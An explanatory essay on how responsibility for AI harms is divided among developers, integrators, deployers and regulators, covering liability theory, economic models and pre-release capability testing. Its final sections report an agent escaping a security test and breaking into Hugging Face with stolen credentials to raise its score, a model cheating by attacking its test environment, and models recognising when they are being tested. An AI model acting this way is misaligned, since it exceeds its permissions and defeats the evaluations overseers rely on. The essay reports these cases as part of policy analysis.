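# Dividing responsibility for AI among developers, deployers and regulators

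## The actors and the meanings of responsibility

In law, ethics and public administration, responsibility for artificial intelligence concerns who must take care that an AI system works as it should, and who must answer when it harms someone. Both questions are fairly easy to answer for a simple tool, because the person using it usually understands and controls it. An AI system seldom has one such person. One company trains a model, another turns it into a product, and a bank, hospital or public office then uses the product on people who had no say in any of it.

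In an invented but realistic case, a county benefits office that pays rent support to many thousands of people buys a tool from a software company to find false claims. The tool reads each claim file, marks some as suspect and gives a short written reason. The software company rents access to the underlying model from a large AI laboratory rather than training its own. The model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many kinds of task and is used in many different products. A caseworker reviews each flag and can suspend the payment. One day the tool wrongly flags a truthful claim, and the woman who filed it goes two months without rent support.

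### From the developer to the affected person

The laboratory in this example is the developer, the organisation that trains a model or builds an AI system. The software company is the integrator, because it builds another company's model into a product for a particular task. The county is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work, and the claimant is the affected person. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain and adds that it often includes several integrators, working one after another or side by side.

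The developer knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail. It controls the training, and can change or withdraw the model as long as customers reach it through the developer's servers. It does not know how people will use the model, and may not know that a county is using it to read benefit claims. The integrator writes the model's instructions, sets how suspicious a file must look before the tool flags it, and designs the caseworker's screen. Integrators are often smaller than developers and have less technical skill, as Reed and colleagues point out, yet they adapt the model for use in the places where harm occurs.

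The county knows its claimants, its forms and what happens to a file after it is flagged. It decides whether to buy the tool, who reviews the flags and how quickly payments stop. But it may not know what risks its suppliers built in. Reed and colleagues give three reasons. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when the parts are combined. Suppose the model reads handwriting slightly less well than type, and the integrator's tool treats an unreadable answer as a sign of concealment. Neither trait does much damage alone. In a county where older people fill in paper forms by hand, the combination sends pensioners to the fraud desk, and neither supplier could have seen this in its own tests.

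The claimant knows better than anyone whether her claim is true, and she controls almost nothing.

Independent auditors and regulators stand outside the chain. An auditor examines an organisation's claims about its system, but can learn only as much as its access allows. It can publish a finding but usually cannot make anyone act on it. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but often does so only after harm has occurred and with less technical knowledge than the firms it supervises. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports that participants at a Singapore meeting of industry, government and academia worried about this knowledge gap.

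Authors use the same word for different parties in the chain. EU law calls the developer the "provider", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as whoever develops a model or system, or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name. The integrator is therefore also a provider, a "downstream" one. The EU's "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system, here the county. Reed and colleagues find the EU's vocabulary unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the integrator, as does Norhashim.

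| Term | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider | Developer | The AI laboratory |
| Integrator | Downstream provider | Deployer | The software company |
| Deployer | Deployer | User | The county benefits office |
| Affected person | Affected person | Recipient | The claimant |

### Four senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for the two months without rent can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in the 1960s that such questions have more than one meaning, using a story about a drunken sea captain that Karin Boxer quotes in full in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. The captain said that the winter storms were responsible,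 and storms can be responsible in that sense too. Doctors judged him sane and so responsible for his actions. The courts held him responsible for negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he remained morally responsible for the deaths.

Hart sorted these into role, cause, liability and capacity, with liability covering both legal and moral liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the scheme. It leaves out capacity because it assumes that the people involved can reason and control themselves, and it treats legal liability and moral responsibility as separate senses. Applied to the county, the adapted scheme gives four different questions.

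Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues hold that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. If the county tells its caseworker to examine every flag carefully and also to close sixty files a day, the duty to examine flags is unachievable and conflicts with the duty to close files.

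Causal responsibility is much easier to establish. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The laboratory's model, the integrator's threshold, the county's rule of suspending first and the caseworker's click are all causes by this test. Identifying them can help an investigator prevent the next wrong flag, but it does not show who, if anyone, was at fault.

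Blame requires more than having caused the outcome. The party must also have been practically able to do otherwise, been reasonably able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of the care that people owe one another. A caseworker who has three minutes per file and cannot see the evidence behind the flag may not meet the conditions about choice and foresight, even if they clearly made the click that led to the outcome.

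The law has its own tests for who owes compensation. In negligence, the most common route to compensation in English-speaking legal systems, the claimant must show that a party owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm the duty was meant to prevent. But a party can owe compensation without deserving blame. An employer pays for wrongs its staff commit, and the maker of a defective product can be liable without fault.

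People who confuse these senses of responsibility tend to punish whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the safety driver was negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. She pleaded guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company, though others had also contributed to the death and had also had duties.

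All four inquiries could be answered without anyone explaining to the claimant what happened to her. Accountability adds a duty to explain. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences only have to be possible. By this definition, a county that posts a description of its fraud tool on its website is transparent but not accountable, since no particular body is questioning it. It is accountable if it must defend the suspension before a tribunal that can restore the payment. The forum need not be able to impose consequences itself. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations and rely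 on a parliament to put pressure on the minister.

This duty to explain is arguably more basic than blame. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) argues that Hart was too preoccupied with blame, and that being responsible fundamentally means being able to give an intelligible account of oneself, by way of justification or excuse. That seems right for the claimant, who probably wants to know why her money stopped before she wants anyone punished. People have to give her that account because the tool cannot. A language model will produce a plausible explanation on request, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation need not reflect how the model reached its output.

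### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Those people may each have a good excuse. The laboratory published a warning that the model makes mistakes. The integrator's contract requires a human check, the county employed a caseworker to do it, and the caseworker relied on the tool. Each excuse is partly true. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about governments, named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought one could still judge individuals' responsibility by what they contributed. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing, where many people and companies make parts of a system that can fail in combination.

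In the problem of many hands, the knowledge and control that could have prevented the harm existed but were scattered among many people. People hold a machine's maker or operator responsible on the assumption that someone can predict and control what it does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias went further, arguing that a machine that learns keeps changing its behaviour until neither its maker nor its operator can predict it, and that holding either of them responsible would then be unjust. Since the machine cannot bear responsibility itself, the result is a "responsibility gap".

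AI agents have strengthened this argument. A person sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means, can use other AI systems to help, and acts on outside systems without waiting for approval. Reed and colleagues report that the Mills Review, which the UK's financial regulator published in 2026, recognised that AI-mediated decisions may have outcomes for which the regulator can find no responsible party.

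Porter and colleagues take the opposite view. An AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, so it is not a moral agent, and no legal system treats it as a person. They conclude that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it can disappear. This does not answer Matthias, who thought it would disappear. But their framework suggests a better answer, because it separates a system's outputs from the human decisions around them. Even if nobody could have foreseen that the tool would flag this claimant, anyone at the county could have foreseen that it would flag some honest people. The county still chose to stop payments before hearing from them, and one can judge that choice without understanding the model.

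Some of the gap remains, because there may be nobody to blame if every party tested carefully, warned honestly and checked sensibly, and the harm still happened. Matthias meant his argument to cover legal liability as well, but it is weaker there because product liability and employers' liability already make parties pay for harm that was not their fault.

### A four-part division of duties

Because blame is hard to assign afterwards, it makes sense to settle duties beforehand. One proposal divides them into four sets. Developers test what their models can do before release. Deployers answer for the context in which they use a system. Institutions keep a protected audit trail from which an outsider can reconstruct events, and preserve a human's real authority to overrule the system and the affected person's right of appeal. Regulators penalise organisations for what they did, regardless of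 the paperwork they filed. The proposal reasons that each duty should fall on the party with the knowledge and control to carry it out at reasonable cost.

In the example, the laboratory tests the model, and the county checks that the tool works on its own claimants' files. The county must also keep the records and hear the appeal, so one fairly small public office is responsible for two of the four parts. The integrator set the threshold that produced the wrong flag but has no part of its own, and a workable version must include one for it.

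The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, divides duties in a related way. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, it has two regimes, regulating AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. If the county were in the EU, the laboratory would come under the rules for models. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The integrator and the county would come under the rules for systems, which are strictest for "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists certain uses of AI to give access to essential public services as high-risk, so the fraud tool would probably count. The high-risk duties have not begun.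 The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. If a public authority already had the tool in service before the 2027 date, the integrator and the county would have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the tool's design changed significantly in the meantime.

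## Why knowledge, control and cost decide who should act

A duty prevents harm only if whoever holds it can foresee the harm and do something about it. No single organisation in an AI supply chain can do both for every harm, because one knows the model, another knows the product and a third knows the people whose files go into it. This supports dividing the duties among them, but a law could instead put every duty on one company and leave it to buy the others' help. The case for division therefore also depends on what each precaution costs and whether one company can check on another.

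### What a duty-holder must foresee

The county has no access to the model's training, so it cannot fulfil a duty to retrain it. Nor can the laboratory fulfil a duty to protect the county's claimants if it does not know that the county is a customer. Reed and colleagues report that Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, hold that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time.

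Applied strictly, this condition might excuse everyone. Reed and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless someone can explain how the system works. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* calls this the "foreseeability gap". It proposes basing liability on why the system failed, which would require developers to track where each part of their work came from.

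Fraser and Suzor respond by changing what a party has to foresee. They borrow from system safety, an engineering field that has studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. They treat a hazard as a set of conditions, including what the system lets people do, where they use it and how the organisation around it works. Fraser's *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* gives the example of companion chatbots. Several users became dependent on them, and acted when the chatbots encouraged self-harm or violence. No engineer could have predicted those particular messages. But in more than one case companies had marketed the product to people with mental illness and let children use it, and users could pick personas such as a "possessive girlfriend". People chose each of these conditions and could have chosen differently. Computer scientists have also known since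 the 1960s that people attribute a personality to even simple chat programs.

This makes foreseeability depend on how one describes the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects people injured by AI agents to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe it in detail. Abungu argues that it would be wrong to excuse a developer just because the exact causal path was new. That seems right, but a description can also be too general. A sensible test is whether it would have pointed the party to something it could do differently. "The model will sometimes be wrong" fails this test because it is true of every model and gives the county nothing to act on. "The tool will flag some honest people, and we will stop their payments the same day" passes because it points to a precaution, asking people before stopping their payments.

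### Who knows and controls what

Real supply chains are longer and less tidy than the one in the county example. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model developers and searched the web for news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations from these documents. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations.

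The companies that build and deploy AI form a network rather than a chain. The same company may train models, rent out computing power and sell finished products, so it supplies some organisations and depends on others. Data from users often flows back to developers, who use it to improve the models. Because few companies are only developers or only deployers, a duty has to attach to the role a company plays for a particular system.

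The map is most detailed around the large developers, because the search began with them, and it leaves out private deals. A county office that buys from a small software firm would probably not appear on it. The map also shows who deals with whom, which is only indirect evidence of who knows what.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", which limits how much of the chain an organisation can see. Control is also limited. A buyer of traditional software received a program and ran it. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain*, a law firm's summary of the same paper, explains that with AI the data instead pass through services run by different companies, each of which controls its own service. When the county uploads a claim, the file goes to the integrator's server and then to the laboratory's. The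 county can stop sending files, but it cannot inspect or change what happens to them. The laboratory can change the model overnight, and the county may find out only because the flags look different.

The laboratory also could not make the fraud tool safe by itself, however well it knew the model. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a core assumption of the field is that technical choices about a model cannot alone make a system safe. Safety also depends on the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around them.

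### What care costs

When several parties could prevent a harm, a standard economic answer is that the one who can do so at the lowest cost should act. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result, a test that depends on knowledge and control as well as cost.

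Suppose that careful testing costs the developer $40,000 and careful checking costs the deployer $30,000. (The integrator counts as part of the developer here, to keep the example to two parties.) Expected harm is the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. In thousands of dollars, the possibilities are:

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
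| Neither | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Developer only | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Deployer only | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Both | 70 | 40 | 110 |

The deployer is the cheapest cost avoider, because it can prevent 100 of harm for 30, while the developer would prevent 80 for 40. If the law makes the deployer pay for all harm, the deployer takes care, and the total cost of care and remaining harm is 130. But the developer then has no reason to spend 40 to prevent another 60 of harm. Holding only the cheapest cost avoider liable therefore misses the best outcome, in which both take care.

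A deployer could in principle use a contract to pay the developer to take care. If the deployer must pay for all harm, it saves 60 when the developer takes care, so it should be willing to cover the developer's cost of 40. This is a serious argument against dividing duties by law, and it works where the deployer has bargaining power and can check what it has bought. It doesn't work for a county that has no bargaining power because it is one customer among thousands, and can't check the product because it can't see the laboratory's tests.

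Sharing the losses does not solve the problem either. If each party pays half of whatever harm occurs, the deployer will take care regardless of what the developer does. When the developer is careless, for example, spending 30 cuts the deployer's half of the harm from 100 to 50. But the developer will not spend 40 on testing, because that would cut its half only from 50 to 20, a saving of 30. With only the deployer taking care, the total is 130 again.

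No other fixed split would work, because each party pays the full cost of its own care and gets only part of the benefit. If the deployer is careful, the developer would spend 40 on testing to prevent 60 in harm, so testing pays for itself only if the developer bears at least two thirds of the harm. If the developer is careful, the deployer would spend 30 to prevent 80, so it must bear at least three eighths. Those shares add up to slightly more than the whole loss.

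Setting a standard of conduct works better than making one party pay for all harm. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared liability rules by the incentives they create to reduce accident losses. In his two-party model, an injurer and a victim each choose how much care to take, and an accident becomes less likely as either takes more. The best outcome has the lowest sum of care costs and expected harm. If the injurer always compensates the victim in full, the victim has no reason to be careful. A developer is in a similar position when the deployer pays for everything.

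The same reasoning can apply to two companies. Suppose a regulator requires the developer to test and the deployer to check. If one company falls short, it pays for the harm, and if both do, each pays half. When the deployer is careful, the developer can spend 40 on testing or pay 100 for the harm. When the developer is careful, the deployer can spend 30 on checking or pay 120. If both are careless, each owes 100. Each company therefore spends less by taking care, whatever the other does, so both take care and the total cost falls to 110.

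That total includes 40 of harm that the victims bear, because both companies met the standard and so neither has to pay. In this comparison, Shavell deliberately ignores who bears losses, aversion to risk and the cost of running the legal system. A law could make the deployer pay the remaining 40 without weakening either company's incentive, since the deployer's bill of 70 would be lower than the 120 it would owe for careless checking.

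The standard has other weaknesses. To set it, the regulator must know roughly what care costs and how much harm it prevents, but the companies with those figures have a reason to overstate the costs. A company that meets the standard also has no reason to use the system less. If the county screened twice as many claims, the harm left with claimants might double to 80, and the county would still owe them nothing.

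### How a weak rule for one company can lower safety

In the care example, the developer and deployer choose at the same time. In reality, a developer moves first and can plan around the rules that bind companies further along the chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a developer (the "generalist"), which builds a general-purpose model, and an integrator (the "domain specialist"), which adapts it for a particular use.

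In the game, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer brings the technology to some level of safety, and the integrator then raises it or leaves it as it is. If either company refuses to take part, both get nothing.

Each company maximises its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. Let *a* be the developer's level of safety, *b* the final level and *d* the developer's share of revenue. With the cost and revenue rates set to 1, the payoffs are:

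Developer: *d* × *b* − *a*²

Integrator: (1 − *d*) × *b* − (*b* − *a*)²

Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. The integrator stops after adding (1 − *d*)/2 to safety, when the next step would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. By the same reasoning, the developer stops at *d*/2. Together they add 0.5 however they split the revenue. If they split it equally, each contributes 0.25 and earns 0.1875.

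Suppose the regulator requires the integrator's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.50 it would have reached without the rule. The developer knows that the integrator must then reach 0.49 even if the developer contributes nothing. So the developer invests nothing, which loses it 0.005 in revenue but saves it 0.0625 in costs. The integrator does all the work for almost no profit, and safety falls to 0.49.

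A lower floor can do more damage. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes it profitable for the developer to invest nothing, and the product ends up at the floor. A floor of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the integrator has this effect. In their worked example, the companies bargain after learning of the 0.49 floor. The developer does half the work, takes about 88% of the revenue and leaves the integrator with no profit.

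Floors on the developer change the result. With an equal split of revenue, the formulas give these outcomes:

| Safety floor | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Integrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Integrator 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.5, integrator 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

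When floors bind both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation. They could have agreed to the same safety levels themselves, but neither could have relied on the other to keep the agreement. Once the developer has invested, the integrator earns most by adding only 0.25, whatever it promised. Regulation makes the promise binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

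A minimum safety standard for the developer alone also raises safety, but at the developer's expense. The EU is in a loosely similar position until December 2027, where rules for general-purpose models are in force but those for high-risk systems are not yet. The comparison is loose because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks but does not set a level of safety they must reach.

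The model rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that revenue rises with safety, which requires customers to recognise a safer product and be willing to pay for it. Neither company's payoff includes harm to people who are not customers, such as the county's claimants. Both companies know each other's costs and comply fully with the floors. The integrator cannot make the technology less safe, although real integrators can remove safeguards. A unit of safety is worth the same whoever supplies it. The backfiring depends on this last assumption, because the developer can cut its effort only if the integrator can make up the shortfall. If only the developer could fix a flaw, a floor on the integrator might force the developer to act or drive the integrator out of the market.

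Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak safety floors backfired in these games too, mainly when they applied to the integrator. These results give a reason not to regulate the integrator alone, even though it needs duties of its own, but they are not evidence of how often real rules backfire.

### Intention as a rival criterion

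All of these arguments depend on who could have prevented the harm. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) asks instead what each party meant to do. Machine learning always starts with a goal that a person has chosen, such as predicting the next word or maximising a score, and people make further deliberate choices at every later stage. Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, sorts these choices into five layers.

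| Layer | What people choose | In the county example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system optimises | The laboratory and its investors |
| 1. Training | Data, design and feedback | The laboratory |
| 2. Deployment | Instructions, safeguards and audience | The integrator and the county |
| 3. Use | Particular requests and inputs | The caseworker |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to notice and correct harm | The county and the caseworker |

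A party bears more responsibility the more specifically it intended the harmful output and the more easily it could have foreseen that kind of harm. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will come up, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. The fair die's maker may still be at fault if a rare run of results is dangerous and buyers get no warning. For each party, a court would ask whether the conduct was the party's own, whether that conduct caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the loss the party should bear.

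Asking who had the clearest intention often leads to the same answer as asking who had knowledge and control. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Hilbert's account, the agent took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days to try to improve its test score. The people running the test had chosen the score as its goal and switched off safety controls. They had the clearest intention of anyone involved and were also best placed to prevent the break-in.

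The two criteria diverge when a party intended very little but could have prevented a lot. Suppose the laboratory's engineers know that the model misreads some handwriting. They never had fraud detection in mind, so their intention towards a wrongly flagged pensioner is very unspecific, yet publishing the error rate would cost them almost nothing. Hilbert can still hold them responsible, because the scheme counts what a party knew or should have known. But their responsibility then rests on foreseeability, and intention adds little. Investors raise the opposite problem, because Hilbert places them in the founding layer for helping to choose the objective, though many of them could neither foresee a particular harm nor do much to stop it.

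### When harm arises only in combination

The handwriting problem is a harder test if nobody has noticed how the model's weakness combines with the integrator's rule about unreadable answers.

It is not always best for every party to take every precaution. Suppose the expected harm is 100, and that fixing either component would remove all of it. Improving the model would cost the laboratory 40, while sending unreadable answers to a person would cost the integrator 5. Only the integrator should act. A standard that required both repairs would waste 40, because improving the model would prevent no further harm. In the earlier care example, by contrast, the developer's testing was still worth its cost after the deployer had taken care.

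The cost test can identify the integrator as the one who should act only after somebody has noticed that the combination is a problem. Before that, the laboratory knows of a small weakness and the integrator has a rule that seems reasonable. A duty to look for such problems is more useful, and it should fall on whoever first has the parts together. The laboratory has to tell both the integrator and the county that handwriting is a weak point. The integrator can then try badly written forms on the finished tool. Only the county has its claimants' real forms, and it could compare the flags on a few hundred handwritten claims with those on typed ones before stopping any payments.

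*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws similar considerations from the law on suppliers of raw materials and components. It proposes that courts consider each party's relative expertise and when in the system's life a precaution would be most efficient. Courts would also consider the context of deployment, whether a component supplier should have foreseen the specific use, and how far each party took part in causing the harm.

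Hilbert's criterion gives a less definite answer. Every choice was deliberate, but nobody meant to cast suspicion on pensioners. The integrator comes closest, because it decided that unreadable answers should count against the claimant. Whether the laboratory or the county should come next is unclear. When contributions are impossible to separate, Hilbert falls back on joint and several liability, which lets the claimant recover the full loss from any one of them. This helps the claimant but does not settle who should have tested the combination beforehand. Hilbert lists supply chains with many parties as a gap in the framework. One remedy he suggests comes from American law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor pays a share and must prove its case if it disputes the amount.

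Testing will not find every dangerous combination. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that unexpected interactions between failures are inevitable in systems whose parts are complex and closely linked. AI agents that work through chains of tools and other models, with no independent checks in between, can have both properties. Every safeguard added after a failure makes the system more complex. Singhal would hold people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. When nobody could have known about a combination, the ability to intervene matters most. In the example, this suggests that the county should act, because it can see that an unusual number of its pensioners are losing their payments and can restore the money the same day.

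## What developers can learn by testing capabilities before release

The laboratory in the county example will probably never see a claim form, but for a few weeks or months it is the only organisation that has the finished model. Nobody else can test the model in that time without the laboratory's permission, which is the main reason to make developers responsible for testing capabilities before release. Such tests can reveal abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere, but they reveal much less about how a model will behave once thousands of organisations are using it.

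### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation is meant to measure the most that a skilled and determined user could get from a model. Testers give the model good tools and many attempts, and try to remove anything that would make it refuse. Developers also make three other kinds of assessment.

| Assessment | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Can the model do this at all? | Can it break into a well-protected browser? |
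| Test of tendencies | How often does it do this when nobody asks? | How often does it cheat on an ordinary task? |
| Test of safeguards | Can a user get round the protections? | How often does a trick get the model to help with a chemical weapon? |
| Risk assessment | How likely and how serious is the harm, given all the evidence? | Could the model sabotage the company that built it? |

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on pre-release tests, shows why capabilities and safeguards need separate tests. Mythos 5 scored much higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at tasks such as turning software flaws into attacks. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detect such requests and pass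 them to the older model. Fable 5's score alone would therefore have made the new model seem no better at hacking than the old one.

Safeguards also come in layers, and one layer can hide a weakness in another. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full safeguards refused to help with evading biological screening. But when OpenAI switched off the separate filters around an early version, the model itself rarely refused, a problem that testing only the finished product would have missed. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

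A risk assessment draws on test results and on evidence that tests don't provide. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers the specific ways a model could cause harm, how people use it, what the company saw during training, and relevant abilities such as keeping secrets.

### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a company policy that ties levels of capability to safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company applied it to GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model that SecureBio tested.

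The company first identifies a way a model could do severe harm, in this case by attacking computer systems, and then sets a threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

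Next, the testers try to get the model's best performance. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models build attacks from known flaws. This result was of limited use because the model may have seen those flaws in its training data, and a perfect score leaves no room to measure further improvement. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that had not been made public. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI ran the benchmark with access that ordinary customers do not get.

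A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can appear less capable in tests than it is. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability.

The company then compares the results with the threshold and decides what to do. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model, about seven months after releasing the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests that used known tricks for bypassing safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task, and at first limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers.

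Astra was a fairly clear case, but Anthropic had a harder one in biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the company's two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In June, Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 between the two thresholds, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

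To test whether Mythos 5.2, released in November, had reached the second threshold, CB-2, Anthropic had teams of people use the model on difficult research tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

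Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports at length, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic does not explain what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because a line does not constrain a company very tightly if the company can decide what counts as crossing it after seeing the results. A fixed score would be stricter but might soon be out of date, as ExploitBench was. A company could at least write down before each test which results would change its mind.

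### How much a clean result proves

One success is enough to show that a capability exists. If a model builds a working attack once in 60 attempts, someone who can make 200 independent attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing for a tendency means measuring how often the model fails, and showing that failures are rare takes a surprisingly large number of trials.

Suppose a developer runs 60 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so a model that fails an average of once in 20 uses would still pass about one such test in 22. The chance is 5% when the failure rate is about 4.9%. That rate is the upper limit at 95% confidence, so the developer has good grounds to reject any higher rate but not a lower one. A rate of 4.9% would produce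 almost 50,000 failures in a million comparable uses, but the test result is also consistent with no failures at all.

| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

As a rule of thumb, if a behaviour never appears in testing, a developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below three divided by the number of trials. A developer can run 30,000 trials if the test consists of short questions that a computer marks, but not if each trial takes a team of biologists two days.

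The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Running one task 60 times does not meet the first condition, because the model may handle that task well and a slightly different one badly. The second is harder to check. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

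### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because engineers had deliberately written software that detected test conditions and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. Language models also seem to have become able to recognise tests, but as an unintended by-product of becoming more capable.

Fortune (October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, and had told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Signs of this awareness have since become more common. Anthropic called its rates in Mythos 5 significant and noted that the model did not always put it into words. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra had. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, saw signs in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra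 at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast.

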